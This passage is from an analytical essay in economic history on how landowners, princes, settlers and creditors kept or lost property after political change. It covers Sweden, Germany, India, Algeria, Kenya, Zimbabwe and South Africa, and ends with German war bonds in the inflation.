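Albertus and Menaldo describe how Sweden's upper house worked from 1866. Only men with a large income or real estate worth at least 80,000 riksdaler could sit in it. County and city councils chose its members, and in council elections people who paid more tax had more votes. In a tenth of districts, three or four voters could decide the result. The upper house repeatedly blocked wider suffrage.

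By 1907 Sweden's Conservative prime minister, Lindman, had concluded that nearly all men would soon get the vote, and decided to set the terms before others did. The reform of 1909 gave them the vote for the lower house but also introduced proportional representation, so that the Conservatives would keep seats in districts where they were now a minority. The upper house kept its weighted voting until after the First World War. It vetoed equal voting as late as 1918, but revolution then broke out in Germany, and the Conservatives gave way because they feared the same in Sweden. Parliament removed the last wealth requirement for sitting in the upper house in 1933 and abolished the house in 1970.

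*The Wealth of the Richest* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2017), a study of estate inventories, suggests that the greatest landowners mostly did not move their money into industry and finance, although such a move is a common explanation for the survival of old fortunes. Between 1750 and 1900, untitled nobles raised the share of their wealth in shares, bonds and loans from 23% to 53%. Counts and barons did the opposite, and land rose from 37% to 69% of what they owned. Albertus and Menaldo offer some support for the common explanation. They note that nobles funded most of the protected manufacturing ventures of the eighteenth century, and that private wealth in deposits, bonds and loans grew very fast before 1911, though national totals like this don't show whose money moved.

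In 1900 these titled families were about five times as rich as the untitled ones, probably in large part because land prices quadrupled between 1850 and 1900 while consumer prices rose by less than a third. Some great estates also ran iron or copper works, but the Swedish nobles who diversified most were not the ones who stayed richest. The nobility's share of private wealth fell from 29% in 1750 to 5% in 1900, mostly because wealth outside the nobility grew. This decline happened before ordinary Swedes could vote.

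Sweden's farmers may be a better explanation. Many already owned their land, so a politician could not win them over by promising to break up estates. Bengtsson writes in *The social origins of democracy in Sweden* that they also did not organize separately from nobles and other landowners until the 1920s. When the farmers' party allied with the Social Democrats in 1933, it asked for higher farm prices, which would have helped large landowners too.

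Albertus and Menaldo give the constitution more credit, arguing that its biases held back redistribution for decades and that taxes and spending rose sharply after Sweden abolished the upper house. Government spending did rise from about 35% of national income in the 1960s to an average of 63% in the 1980s. But by their own account the Social Democrats had controlled the upper house since 1941, so it can hardly have restrained them in the 1960s. Proportional representation is a more plausible restraint, since it usually denied them a majority in the lower house, but Sweden kept it after 1970.

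The most serious threat to private capital came in 1976, when the trade unions proposed that large firms issue new shares every year, worth a fifth of profits, to funds that the unions would control. In a firm that earned 10% a year on its capital, the funds would have owned about half the shares after 35 years. Parliament adopted a much weaker version in 1983, and a later government abolished the funds. The plan did not threaten farmland. Bengtsson and colleagues report that old noble families still accounted for 31 of the 50 largest holders of arable land in the early 2000s.

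### Germany

The revolution of November 1918 removed every reigning German prince within weeks but left most of their property in dispute. The new republican states had to work out which palaces, forests and paintings had belonged to the ruler as head of state and which to the family. Many of these disputes went to courts whose judges had made their careers under the monarchy, and the princes often won.

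In 1926 Germany's Communists and Social Democrats forced a referendum on taking all the princes' property without compensation. About 14.5 million people voted yes and fewer than 600,000 voted no, but the proposal failed. The government had declared that the proposal would change the constitution, so it needed the approval of half of all eligible voters, about 20 million people. The princes' supporters told people to stay at home. In a village where only supporters of the proposal were voting, anyone who went to the polling station showed the local landowner which side they were on.

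The threshold therefore saved the princes' property, but it worked because too few people outside the left voted yes. The yes side won about four million more votes than the two parties had received in the previous election, but its total was still only 36% of the electorate. That October, Prussia settled with the Hohenzollerns, the former imperial family. Prussia got most of the palaces, and the family and its branches kept nearly 100,000 hectares of land and received 15 million marks.

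The Soviet army's arrival in 1945 made these legal protections irrelevant. In September the authorities in the Soviet occupation zone began seizing every estate of more than 100 hectares, including its buildings, animals and machines, without compensation. They took about 7,000 of these estates, covering some 2.5 million hectares, as well as smaller farms owned by people they classed as Nazis or war criminals. Many owners also had to leave their home district. Owners who had opposed Hitler lost their land too. Most of the land went to labourers, small farmers and refugees, whom the East German state later pushed into collective farms.

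The British and Americans ordered land reforms in their zones too, but these compensated owners and redistributed far less land. A family with estates on both sides of the new border could lose everything in the east and keep most of what it had in the west.

Those who lost land in the east expected to recover it when Germany reunified in 1990. Instead the two German governments agreed that the seizures of 1945 to 1949 would stand, although owners could reclaim many properties that East Germany had taken later. Parliament wrote this into the constitution, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in 1991. Constitutional entrenchment thus protected the earlier seizures against the former owners' claims. A 1994 law offered them limited payments but excluded anyone whose family member had substantially supported the Nazis.

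That exclusion became the main obstacle for the Hohenzollerns, because the last crown prince had publicly backed Hitler. Historians argued for years about how much his support had mattered, and the family dropped its lawsuits in 2023. In May 2025 the German government announced a settlement that would keep most of some 27,000 disputed objects in public museums. The family still owns its ancestral castle in the south-west, which the Soviet army never reached.

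### India's princes

When British rule ended in 1947, more than 550 princes governed about two-fifths of India's territory. The new government wanted to absorb their states quickly. Most princes first handed over control of defence, foreign affairs and communications, then soon signed agreements merging their states into India. In exchange, each ruler kept specified private property, such as palaces and jewels, and received a tax-free annual pension called a privy purse.

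The Nizam, the ruler of Hyderabad, refused to join India. Hyderabad was the most populous princely state, and the Nizam was often described as the richest man in the world. In September 1948 the Indian army took the state in five days. An official mission later estimated that at least 27,000 people had died in the violence during and after the invasion, most of them Muslims. The Nizam kept most of his private fortune and received the largest purse of any prince, 5 million rupees a year. He had lost his bargaining power, but the government still found him useful and was able to treat him like the princes who had signed early.

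Moving money abroad did not make it safe. As Hyderabad fell, one of its officials transferred about £1 million from a London bank account to Pakistan's representative in Britain. The Nizam tried to cancel the transfer, India and Pakistan both claimed the money, and the bank froze it. In 2019, 52 years after the Nizam's death, an English court ruled for India and the Nizam's heirs. The fund had grown to £35 million by then.

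India's 1950 constitution guaranteed the purses, exempted them from income tax, and charged them directly to the national treasury, so Parliament did not have to vote on them each year. A government needed the support of two-thirds of the members voting in each house of Parliament to repeal the guarantee.

In the late 1960s Prime Minister Indira Gandhi moved to the left and set out to end the princes' purses. By then they cost less than 50 million rupees a year, a tiny part of the budget, so her motive was mainly political. In September 1970 the lower house passed an amendment to abolish them. In the upper house the vote was 149 to 75, a fraction of a vote short of the required two-thirds. The next day the president issued an order that stopped recognizing the princes as rulers, which ended their right to a purse.

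The princes sued. The government argued that the constitution barred courts from hearing disputes about the princes' agreements, but the Supreme Court rejected this and struck down the order in December 1970. The guarantee had so far survived opposition from the prime minister, the president and a large majority of Parliament. Gandhi then called an early election and won more than two-thirds of the lower house. The new Parliament passed the amendment in December 1971, ending the purses, and the Supreme Court upheld their abolition in 1993.

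At an interest rate of 5%, a payment of 1 a year is worth about 13 at the start if it lasts 22 years and 20 if it lasts forever, so the guarantee gave a prince about two-thirds of what a permanent one would have been worth. Prices roughly doubled over those years and the purses did not rise with them, so he received about half the value of a permanent payment that kept up with inflation. A prince who was already old in 1950 may have lost nothing, and most of the loss fell on heirs.

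It also gave the princes time to prepare. The Maharaja of Jaipur turned a palace into a hotel in 1957, and the Maharana of Udaipur did the same a few years later. Other princes went into business or won seats in Parliament. The amendment of 1971 did not take their private property, though wealth taxes and limits on landholding reduced it. Princes who treated the purse as temporary income were in a much better position than those who relied on it to run their households.

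### Comparing the cases

India and Germany both show how an entrenched guarantee can fail even when courts apply it faithfully. The German princes were safe in 1926 because the left needed half the electorate and could mobilize only 36%. The Indian princes were safe in 1970 by a fraction of a vote, but lost that protection after one election. A high threshold protects a minority from a narrow or temporary majority, but it offers little protection against a large and determined one, and none against an invading army that does not recognize the constitution.

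The form of payment is easier to assess. Irish landlords who took cash in 1903 no longer depended on what later governments did. India's princes accepted ongoing payments from the party that had just taken over their states, which stopped paying when it no longer needed their cooperation. This fits Fearon's argument about bargaining early, but few groups could copy the Irish landlords, who needed a government that was rich enough to pay, controlled the country at the time, and preferred buying their land to seizing it.

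The effects of revolution and conquest varied. The German revolution ended the monarchies but left the courts to decide what happened to most of the royal fortunes. India's conquest of Hyderabad left its ruler with a huge income, while the Soviet occupation took everything from landowners who had never held power beyond their estates. The aims of the new rulers seem to have mattered more than how they came to power. India wanted to absorb the princely states without further trouble, while the Soviet Union wanted to destroy the landowners as a class.

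Either Sweden or Britain alone is enough to refute the claim that poor voters will always seize large estates once they have a majority. The Swedish nobility's share of wealth collapsed before mass suffrage arrived, so mass suffrage cannot have caused that collapse. But five cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered, because timing, payment, the mix of assets, foreign occupation and the strength of the tenants all varied at once. Even England and Ireland, which shared a Parliament, differed in religion, national feeling and the size of their farms.

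The division of Germany is the closest of these cases to an experiment. Estate owners on both sides of the dividing line had lived under the same laws until 1945, and the armies drew the line for reasons unrelated to the owners. The case is strong evidence that the occupier determined whether owners kept their estates, although large estates had always been more common in the east.

Some well-known comparisons between countries also rest on mistaken facts. Bengtsson and Kersting (2024), in *The Social Origins of Democracy and Authoritarianism Reconsidered*, found that land was more unequally distributed in Sweden than in Prussia in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Scholars have often used a supposed contrast between Sweden's independent farmers and Prussia's overbearing landlords to explain why democracy lasted in Sweden and failed in Prussia. The two cases are also not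 independent. Swedish conservatives conceded equal voting in 1918 partly because they had just watched the German monarchy fall, so the German revolution contributed to Sweden's peaceful outcome.

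## Case histories: settler minorities after majority rule

Unlike Sweden's nobles and Germany's princes, settler minorities did not belong to the same nation as the voters who took power from them. The majority often regarded the settlers' land as stolen, since colonial armies and laws had taken much of it only a few generations earlier. But many settlers had another country to go to, and a colonial power that might pay for a peaceful transfer of power. The settlements in Algeria (1962), Kenya (1963), Zimbabwe (1979) and South Africa (1993 to 1996) included guarantees for their property. Algeria's guarantee failed within months. Zimbabwe's white farmers kept most of their land for twenty years and then lost nearly all of it. Britain helped to buy out many of Kenya's settlers, and South Africa's property clause is still in force.

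### Algeria

About a million Europeans, roughly a tenth of the population, lived in Algeria when its war of independence ended. They owned some 22,000 farms covering about 2.7 million hectares, including much of the best land. But most settlers were townspeople such as clerks, shopkeepers and mechanics, and many were poorer than the average person in France.

The Evian Accords of March 1962, between France and the National Liberation Front (FLN), gave Algeria's European settlers three years to decide whether to become Algerian citizens, with full civil rights in the meantime. The new state could not take their property without first fixing fair compensation, and this guarantee had no end date. France, a rich outside government, backed the guarantee and promised extra aid for buying out French landowners if Algeria wanted land reform.

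The arrangement collapsed because the settlers fled. The Secret Army Organization, an underground group of settlers and rebel French soldiers, tried to wreck the accords by bombing and shooting Muslims, which made it much more dangerous for Europeans to stay. Kidnappings and killings of Europeans followed. The worst were in Oran on 5 July 1962, where estimates of the dead and missing range from about 100 to 700. More than 600,000 people left for France that year, many within a few weeks of independence.

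Farm workers took over many of the abandoned estates, and other Algerians moved into the empty flats. In August 1962 the provisional authorities allowed local prefects to requisition deserted property, supposedly to protect it until the owners came back. Decrees in March 1963 extended the definition of "vacant" to farms and businesses that were not operating normally, so an owner could lose a farm without leaving the country. That October the government nationalized the farms that foreigners still owned. Algeria paid the settlers almost nothing, and France began to compensate them partially under a 1970 law.

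The leaders who had negotiated at Evian also lost a power struggle inside the FLN that summer. Ahmed Ben Bella won with the army's support, and he owed the settlers nothing. The formal models mostly deal with whether a party will keep its promise once it is stronger, but in Algeria the party split and the faction that had made the promise lost power.

France could have tried to enforce the accords, but it wanted Saharan oil and continued use of its nuclear test sites in the desert. It protested but kept most of its aid flowing. French oil companies, which had capital and engineers that Algeria lacked, kept control of their concessions until 1971. Rajan and Zingales's argument about owners who are hard to replace would predict this, but the companies probably also benefited because the French government cared more about oil than about vineyards.

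### Kenya

Kenya had about 56,000 Europeans in 1962, less than 1% of the population, but colonial law had reserved about 3 million hectares of fertile highland for them, and their farms produced most of the colony's agricultural exports. When Britain made clear in 1960 that Africans would soon govern, farm prices collapsed and settlers who wanted to leave couldn't sell, because hardly anyone would buy land that a new government might take. Farmers in that position stop planting trees and repairing fences, so the colony risked losing much of its export income before independence.

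Britain responded by funding most of the Million-Acre Scheme, which began in 1962, through grants and loans. The World Bank and a British state investment body supplied more. The authorities bought about 1.2 million acres, roughly a sixth of the reserved highlands, and divided the land among some 35,000 African families. Valuers based their estimates on prices from before the crash. The departing farmers got money they could take abroad, as the Irish landlords had in 1903.

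The new farmers went into debt to buy their land. Irish tenants who bought their farms usually paid less each year than they had in rent, but many of the Kenyan families believed they were paying for land the British had stolen from them, and a lot of them fell behind on their loans. Bildad Kaggia, a veteran of the independence struggle, argued that the government should give the land away, and lost his junior government post in 1964. President Jomo Kenyatta later mocked him in public for having gained nothing for himself from independence.

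By then Kenyatta's family and allies were buying large farms, often with official loans. These new owners had as much reason as the old ones to want secure titles, which is probably a major reason the government never turned against the settlers who stayed. White families and foreign companies still own ranches and tea estates, although the 2010 constitution limits non-citizens to leases of at most 99 years. Much of the harm from this arrangement fell on other Kenyans. Disputes over who had received former settler land in the Rift Valley contributed to the violence after the 2007 election, in which more than 1,000 people died.

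### Zimbabwe

In 1979 Britain chaired the Lancaster House conference, which ended the civil war in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe). White people made up about 3% of the population, and white farmers owned about two-fifths of the land. The new constitution let the state force the sale of farms for resettlement only if the owners were underusing them. The state also had to pay an adequate price promptly, in money the owners could send abroad. For ten years, any change to these rules needed a unanimous vote in the House of Assembly, where white voters initially elected 20 of the 100 members.

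In practice the government mostly bought from farmers who wanted to sell. Britain contributed about £44 million, far too little to buy out white farmers as a class. The government planned to resettle 162,000 families and had resettled about a third of them by 1990. White farmers who stayed did well in these years. Robert Mugabe, the new leader, made a former president of their union his first agriculture minister.

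Zimbabwe's Parliament weakened the Lancaster House guarantee soon after its ten-year term ended. A 1990 amendment required "fair" rather than "adequate" compensation and barred the courts from deciding whether an amount was fair. In 1997 the government listed 1,471 farms for acquisition, but it dropped most of them after objections from owners and foreign donors. Mass seizures did not begin until 2000. The guarantee's expiry made seizure easier, but it doesn't explain why the government waited another ten years.

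#### Why the government turned in 2000

Mugabe's hold on power was in doubt by then. In February 2000 voters rejected, by about 55% to 45%, a government draft constitution that would have let the state take farms and leave Britain to pay for the land. Many white farmers had openly supported the new opposition party, the Movement for Democratic Change, and the campaign against the draft. Within weeks, veterans of the independence war and ruling-party supporters began occupying farms. In June the ruling party won 62 of the 120 elected seats in Parliament, and the opposition won 57. Thousands of farmers had to leave in 2000 and 2001, many after violence, according to Nation News' *Zimbabwe makes first compensation payments to white farmers over land grabs* (2025).

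The political-survival explanation is that the government seized land to reward its supporters, punish its opponents, and break up the farms where hundreds of thousands of workers lived, many of whom were likely to vote for the opposition. This explains the timing of the seizures better than any other explanation.

A second explanation for the seizures is unmet demand for land. Resettlement had stalled, the communal areas were crowded, and villagers had already occupied some white farms in 1998 without the government's approval. War veterans had pressured Mugabe into granting them large pensions in 1997, and on this account he followed their movement as much as he led it. About 145,000 households eventually received small farms, far too many for all of them to have been cronies, although well-connected Zimbabweans got many of the larger farms. Demand for land had existed for decades, so it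 doesn't explain why the seizures came in 2000, but without it the government would have had much less to gain from them.

Zimbabwe's government blamed Britain, whose minister for international development, Clare Short, wrote in 1997 that Britain did not accept a special responsibility to pay for land purchases. More British money might well have sped up resettlement in the 1990s, but it seems less likely that it would have stopped a government facing defeat from taking its opponents' farms.

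Race clearly influenced which farms Zimbabwean officials seized, but it was not the only criterion, since they evidently took many from Black owners too. Bloomberg reports that Zimbabwe is now returning 840 farms to Black farmers and about 400 to white ones, along with 67 properties whose foreign owners had treaty protection.

#### What the courts could do

Zimbabwe's Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the farm occupations were illegal, but the police did not clear the farms. The government pressured the chief justice, Anthony Gubbay, into retiring in 2001, and a reshaped court approved the land reform programme later that year. A 2005 constitutional amendment transferred the listed farms to the state and stopped owners from challenging the transfer in court.

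One farmer, Mike Campbell, took his case to the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community, a group of neighbouring states. When his company acquired its farm in 1999, the government certified that it had no interest in the land. In 2008 the tribunal ruled for Campbell and the farmers who had joined his case, and found that the seizures discriminated by race. Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and the member states suspended the tribunal in 2010. Nobody would enforce the farmers' rights under the constitution, the certificate or the tribunal's judgment.

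#### Output and credit

Tobacco was Zimbabwe's main export crop. Farmers sold about 237 million kilograms in 2000 and only about 50 million in 2008, and the economy shrank by more than 40% over roughly the same period. The land seizures contributed to the decline, as did money printing on an enormous scale, a war in Congo and several droughts. But tobacco sales fell much further than the economy as a whole, which suggests that the loss of experienced growers and their credit caused much of the damage.

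Zimbabwe took about 18 years to replace the white farmers' skills, judging by the tobacco harvest alone. By 2018 the crop was larger than in 2000, and small Black farmers grew much of it on contract for merchants who lent them seed and fertilizer. The IMF's *Zimbabwe* (2026) reports another bumper tobacco season, after economic growth of 8.3% in 2025.

Zimbabwe has also been in default and shut out of international capital markets for over 25 years, according to another IMF report. The models in an earlier section suggested that the threat of losing foreign credit might protect a whole class of owners, but it did not deter Zimbabwe's government. The ruling party lost its parliamentary majority in 2008, and Mugabe came second in the first round of that year's presidential election, but he stayed in office after violence drove his opponent out of the runoff. Ordinary Zimbabweans have borne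 most of the cost of the default.

#### Compensation since 2020

Under the $3.5 billion agreement of 2020, former farmers were to get half in cash that year and half over the next four years, according to Africa Confidential. About 3,100 of them voted for the deal, but the government missed the payments. In 2023 it offered bonds instead, and the farmers' organizations split over whether to accept.

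The first payments under the new terms came in April 2025. The Zimbabwe Ministry of Finance's *Government of Zimbabwe delivers on commitment* (2025) reports that 378 farms had claims worth $311 million, of which the government paid 1% in cash. The average claim was therefore about $823,000, and the average cash payment was about $8,200. The government covered the rest with bonds paying 2% interest. Two-year US government bonds paid about 3.8% at the time (Taipei Times, 2025), even though the United States is far more likely to repay its debts.

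Foreign owners whose home countries had signed investment treaties with Zimbabwe before 2000 have done better. Maringe (2025) explains that the constitution entitles these owners, and Black Zimbabweans, to payment for land and improvements. Other white farmers can claim only for improvements, and the constitution makes Britain responsible for the land. In 2024 and 2025 the government paid $40 million for 93 treaty-protected farms, according to Equity Axis' *Zimbabwe pays US$40m as BIPPA compensation enters settlement phase*. That was about a third of what it owed these owners. By mid-2026 it had paid $10.2 million for the first 378 of the other farms, about 3% of their approved claims, according to Marufu's *Govt disburses US$10.2m to ex-farmers*.

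The treaties did not prevent the seizures, and their beneficiaries waited more than twenty years for compensation. The treaties have had some value because Zimbabwe now wants to borrow again. In *Compensation for former commercial farmers*, Shambare reports that lenders treat compensation as a key test for debt relief and new loans. Shambare also reports that white farmers who stayed on their land can now apply for title deeds from the government that cancelled the old ones.

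### South Africa

South Africa's white rulers began negotiating in 1990, while they still controlled the strongest army in the region. In 1992 Joe Slovo, the chairman of the South African Communist Party and an ally of Nelson Mandela, helped break a deadlock by proposing a "sunset clause". Under it, the old regime's officials would keep their jobs, and the main parties would govern together for a fixed period.

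The interim constitution of 1993 set that period at five years. It entitled any party with 5% of the seats in the National Assembly to cabinet posts, and any party with 20% could name a deputy president. The National Party, which had run apartheid, won 20% of the vote in 1994, so its leader, F. W. de Klerk, became one of Mandela's two deputies. The party left the government in 1996, three years early, but little happened to its supporters' property. By then, that property had longer-lasting protection under section 25 of the final constitution.

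#### The property clause

Section 25 of South Africa's constitution, which the *Expropriation Act, 2024* reproduces in full, lets the state expropriate property for a public purpose or in the public interest, which includes land reform. The state must pay "just and equitable" compensation. Market value is only one of five listed factors, along with the current use of the property, how the owner acquired and used it, how much the state invested in it, and the purpose of the expropriation. Section 25 also obliges the state to widen access to land and entitles people who lost property to racist laws after 19 June 1913 to restitution or other redress.

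South Africa allows restitution claims only for land taken after the Natives Land Act of 1913, which confined Black ownership to a small part of the country. Qumba (2025), in *Does the New Expropriation Act 13 of 2024 address Historical Inequalities*, points out that dispossession had a long history before that law made it official. Owners of land taken in the colonial wars of the nineteenth century therefore faced no restitution claims for it.

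The clause leaves a lot to judges, who have been cautious. *The Rights and Wrongs of South African Property Law* (Zenker, Walker and Boggenpoel, 2024) describes the case of Msiza, a labour tenant whose family had worked on a farm since at least 1936 in exchange for the right to live there. In 2004 a court awarded him 46 of the farm's 352 hectares. The owners, who had known of his claim when they bought the farm, wanted more than R4 million for the 46 hectares, based on their value as a site for housing. The Land Claims Court valued them as farmland at R1.8 million, then deducted R300,000 because the owners had invested nothing in the land and the purpose was land reform. The Supreme Court of Appeal restored the R300,000, finding that the lower court had no clear basis for the figure. If a court won't approve a one-sixth discount on facts like these, few owners need to fear being paid nothing.

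To amend section 25, a government needs two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces. The African National Congress (ANC), Mandela's party, won 279 of the 400 seats in 2004, more than two-thirds, and ran every province. It could have rewritten the clause at any time in the next five years but didn't try, so the ANC's restraint, rather than the amendment rule, protected owners in that period.

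Political pressure later grew, and in 2018 South Africa's Parliament adopted a motion on expropriating land without compensation. The Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a radical party founded by expelled ANC members, had proposed it. On 7 December 2021 the resulting constitutional amendment won 204 votes, 63 short of the 267 needed for a two-thirds majority. The ANC and the EFF together had 274 seats, enough to pass it, but the EFF wanted the state to take custody of all land and voted against a text it considered too weak. The two-thirds rule let a party with a tenth of the seats block the amendment, which helped the owners that party most wanted to expropriate.

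#### The Expropriation Act

The government then turned to ordinary legislation, which needs only a simple majority. President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Expropriation Act in December 2024, and the government published it on 24 January 2025 (Ngcukaitobi 2025, *Expropriation Act*). The Act lists four situations in which paying nothing for land may be just: the owner is leaving it idle while waiting for its price to rise, the owner has abandoned it, a public body owns it but got it free and doesn't need it, or the state has already spent at least as much on it as it is worth.

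None of these describes a working farm that its owner bought and improved without subsidies. But the list is not exhaustive, and a separate clause allows for zero compensation in labour tenants' claims like Msiza's. Owners can dispute any offer in court. The risk to ordinary owners therefore still depends mostly on how judges read "just and equitable".

The Act has not yet taken effect. It starts on a date that the president must proclaim, and Moonstone's *SCA's property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law* reports that Ramaphosa had not proclaimed one more than a year after signing the Act. In August 2026 three judges in Cape Town heard five days of argument on whether the Act is constitutional. Hawker (2026) notes in *Unpacked* that one of the challengers is the Democratic Alliance, which sits in Ramaphosa's coalition government and gets most white votes. Another is AfriForum,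 an Afrikaner lobby group.

AfriForum mainly challenges the two clauses on zero compensation. The land-rights group AFRA (2026) argues that paying nothing can be just because the constitution itself demands redress for past dispossession. Its lawyers add, in the Legal Resources Centre's *AFRA Defends the Constitutionality of the Expropriation Act in Landmark Court Challenge*, that landowners who benefited from generations of unpaid labour should not also receive public money. Ramaphosa's lawyers, who are defending the Act, accept that parts of it are badly drafted and told the court that it could remove the problematic wording, according to eNCA's *Ramaphosa's lawyers suggest word changes from Expropriation Act* (2026). If the judges strike down any of the Act, the Constitutional Court will have to confirm their order, so the dispute is likely to run past the end of 2026.

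The Trump administration treated the Expropriation Act as proof that South Africa was seizing land by race (Bizcommunity, 2025). In February 2025, before the state had taken any farms under the Act, the administration cut aid to South Africa and offered Afrikaners admission to the United States as refugees.

#### What white South Africans still own

Apartheid law reserved about 87% of South Africa's land for white people or the state. In 1994 the government promised to redistribute 30% of white farmland within five years, then kept postponing the deadline. The economists Wandile Sihlobo and Johann Kirsten estimate that about a quarter of that farmland has now left white ownership or been the subject of a settled claim. Their figure includes land that Black farmers bought privately, land that the state bought and kept, and claims where families took cash instead of land. Estimates limited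 to official transfers are much lower.

In South Africa's 2017 land audit, white people owned 72% of the farmland registered to individuals and Black Africans owned 4%. As Walker's figures showed, these percentages leave out most private rural land.

Farmland is only a small part of white wealth in South Africa, because farming produces less than 3% of national income. Houses, pensions and shares make up much more, so even a complete transfer of white farms would have left most of the racial wealth gap in place. Czajka and Gethin put average Black wealth at 6% of average white wealth. Black Africans were about 81% of the population and white people about 8%, so white people owned around 60% of the two groups' combined wealth.

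#### Injustice or the price of peace

Poplak argues in *Why the very DNA of most modern democracies is authoritarian in nature* that South Africa's settlement served owners at the public's expense. The wealthy elite negotiated it with another elite that hoped to share the wealth. The property clause, section 25 of the constitution, left apartheid's beneficiaries in control of their assets, and a programme to bring Black investors into business enriched a few politically connected people. Ramaphosa, who led the ANC's negotiators, later became one of the country's richest men. Poplak welcomed the plan to amend section 25 as overdue.

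*'Setting Our Transformation Sights Too Low'* (2024), by scholars who also want faster land reform, offers a good reply. It argues that the state has had the power since 1996 to take land without payment in exceptional circumstances, and it attributes the slow pace of reform to tiny budgets, weak administration, corruption and a lack of political will. The Msiza case suggests that this understates the effect of section 25, since judges have found it hard to approve even a small discount. But the state has rarely tried to expropriate at all and, as Zenker and colleagues report, has sometimes offered owners more than market value, although no clause required it to.

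The case for the settlement is that it may have prevented a coup attempt or a civil war. Political violence killed about 14,000 people between 1990 and 1994. Constand Viljoen, a former head of the armed forces, was organizing tens of thousands of armed Afrikaners and decided only weeks before the election to take part in it instead. White officers still commanded the army and the police, and far more people might have died if the transition had threatened their jobs and homes.

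However, this argument supports some parts of the deal much better than others. A police colonel needed to know that he would keep his salary and pension, and the sunset clause gave him that assurance. Viljoen wanted an Afrikaner homeland and got a promise of talks about one. The property clause mattered more to farmers, banks and mining companies, which could have moved money abroad but weren't going to start a war. South Africa could plausibly have had the same peace with a weaker property clause or a large fund for buying land. Nobody can test this, but the danger of 1994 doesn't justify three decades of underfunded land reform.

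Business also had leverage, because the new government needed investment and had inherited heavy debts. Mandela came out of prison in 1990 committed to nationalizing the mines and banks, but he later recalled that talks with foreign leaders at Davos in 1992, including Communists from China and Vietnam, had changed his mind. In the late 1990s the government allowed Anglo American, South African Breweries and Old Mutual to move their main stock-market listings to London, which put part of the country's largest fortunes further out of its reach.

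### What separated the four countries

| | Algeria | Kenya | Zimbabwe | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who paid the owners** | France, partially, from 1970 | Britain and other lenders, then African farmers through loans | The state and Britain for early sales; the state, very little, for seized farms | The state, usually near market value |
| **Who could leave** | Almost all, as French citizens | Most, and those who sold could take the money | Many, but not with their farms | Skilled people and large companies |
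| **What the economy needed from them** | Technicians and managers, but above all oil companies | Farm exports during the handover | Tobacco exports, food and jobs | Investment, skills and tax |
| **End date of the guarantee** | None for property | None | Ten years | Five years for power-sharing, none for property |
| **Why the government turned** | Flight of owners, workers' occupations, new leaders | It did not | Fear of losing power, with land demand behind it | It has not so far |

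The end date of a property guarantee is a poor predictor of how long owners kept their property. Algeria's guarantee had no end date and lasted a few months, while white farmers in Zimbabwe kept their farms for ten years after their guarantee expired. An end date still matters to owners making plans. A white farmer in Zimbabwe in 1985 could have sold his farm, taken the money abroad and been safe, much as an Indian prince could have turned a palace into a hotel.

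Being able to leave protected individual settlers better than it protected settlers as a group. A settler with a French passport could save his life and perhaps his savings, but each departure made it easier for Algeria to take the settlers' remaining property. A new government has reason to compromise with doctors, engineers and farm managers only while they might still stay. Once most of them had gone, Algeria had already lost their skills and could gain nothing more by sparing their property. South Africa's property owners have left gradually, so the government has always had more investment and taxpayers to lose.

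Outside money protected owners' wealth more than any written promise. The Kenyan settlers who sold kept their money no matter what Kenyatta did next. France offered to fund something similar in Algeria, but the settlers fled before anyone could set it up. Britain put too little into Zimbabwe, and the farmers who stayed depended on the government's goodwill. Still, outside money cannot be the whole explanation, because no foreign government bought out South Africa's owners.

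The need for political support may explain more. Mugabe turned on the farmers when he was close to losing an election. The ANC faced a similar threat in 2024, when it won only 40% of the vote after thirty years of majorities. It could have sought a coalition with the EFF and the party of former president Jacob Zuma, which both wanted expropriation without payment, but it chose the Democratic Alliance. Most South Africans live in towns and tend to care more about jobs than farms, while about two-thirds of Zimbabweans lived in the countryside in 2000. The ANC also had a partner that would keep it in office in exchange for moderate policies, whereas Mugabe's main rivals wanted to replace him and white farmers were helping them.

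These four are also the cases people remember, and they influenced each other. President Samora Machel of Mozambique had seen most Portuguese settlers flee after independence in 1975, and he urged Mugabe not to drive the whites out of Zimbabwe. South Africa's negotiators had watched the quiet first decade after Lancaster House. If they had met in 2003 instead of 1993, after Zimbabwe had seized most of its white-owned farms, the white negotiators might have demanded much stronger guarantees or refused to give up power.

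## Case histories: creditors ruined by inflation and landlords bought out by land reform

Inflation can destroy the value of a creditor's claims without anyone seizing them. German savers lost nearly all the value of their claims this way between 1914 and 1923, and French savers lost most of theirs over several decades. After the Second World War, landlords in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea had to sell land to their governments. The real value of their compensation depended on what the government paid with.

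### A bond in an inflation

Suppose a German bought a 1,000-mark war bond in autumn 1914, when prices were still close to their peacetime level. The bond's face value stayed at 1,000 marks, which bought less as prices rose.

| Date | Wholesale prices (1913 = 1) | What 1,000 marks would buy, in 1913 marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 2.2 | 460 |
| 1920 | 15 | 67 |
| July 1922 | 100 | 10 |
| January 1923 | 2,800 | 0.36 |
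| November 1923 | about 730 billion | about a billionth of a mark |

The bond had lost 93% of its value by 1920 and 99% by July 1922, so the hyperinflation of 1923 destroyed only the last 1%. The yearly interest of 50 marks lost value at the same rate.

Borrowers gained accordingly. By July 1922 a farmer with a 20,000-mark mortgage could pay it off with grain that would have fetched 200 marks before the war, if grain prices had risen as much as other prices. But *Inflating Away the Debt* (Liberty Street Economics, 2023) explains that inflation redistributes wealth this way when it is unexpected. A lender who foresees 10% inflation can ask for 14% interest instead of 4%, but someone who already holds a fixed-rate bond can't raise its rate.

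### Germany

Germany paid for the First World War largely by borrowing from its own citizens. It sold nine war loans, worth nearly 100 billion marks, to millions of people. Karl Helfferich, who ran the treasury, told parliament in 1915 that the defeated enemy would bear the cost. Germany lost and owed reparations, and its post-war governments covered their deficits by having the central bank create money. In November 1923 a new currency replaced the old one, at one new mark to a trillion old marks. At that rate, the government could have paid off 154 billion marks of war debt with 15 pfennigs. Germany's pre-war mortgages, about 40 billion marks in total, were together worth less than one American cent.

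The state was the biggest winner, but private debtors gained too. *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper) Inflation* (Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues, 2025) uses newly digitized company records to compare firms that owed a lot when the inflation began with firms that owed little. The indebted firms' interest costs fell further, their shares did better, and they employed more people. Bankruptcies also fell across the economy. The government limited the gains of house owners with mortgages by holding down rents, and from 1924 it taxed these owners to recover part of the windfall.

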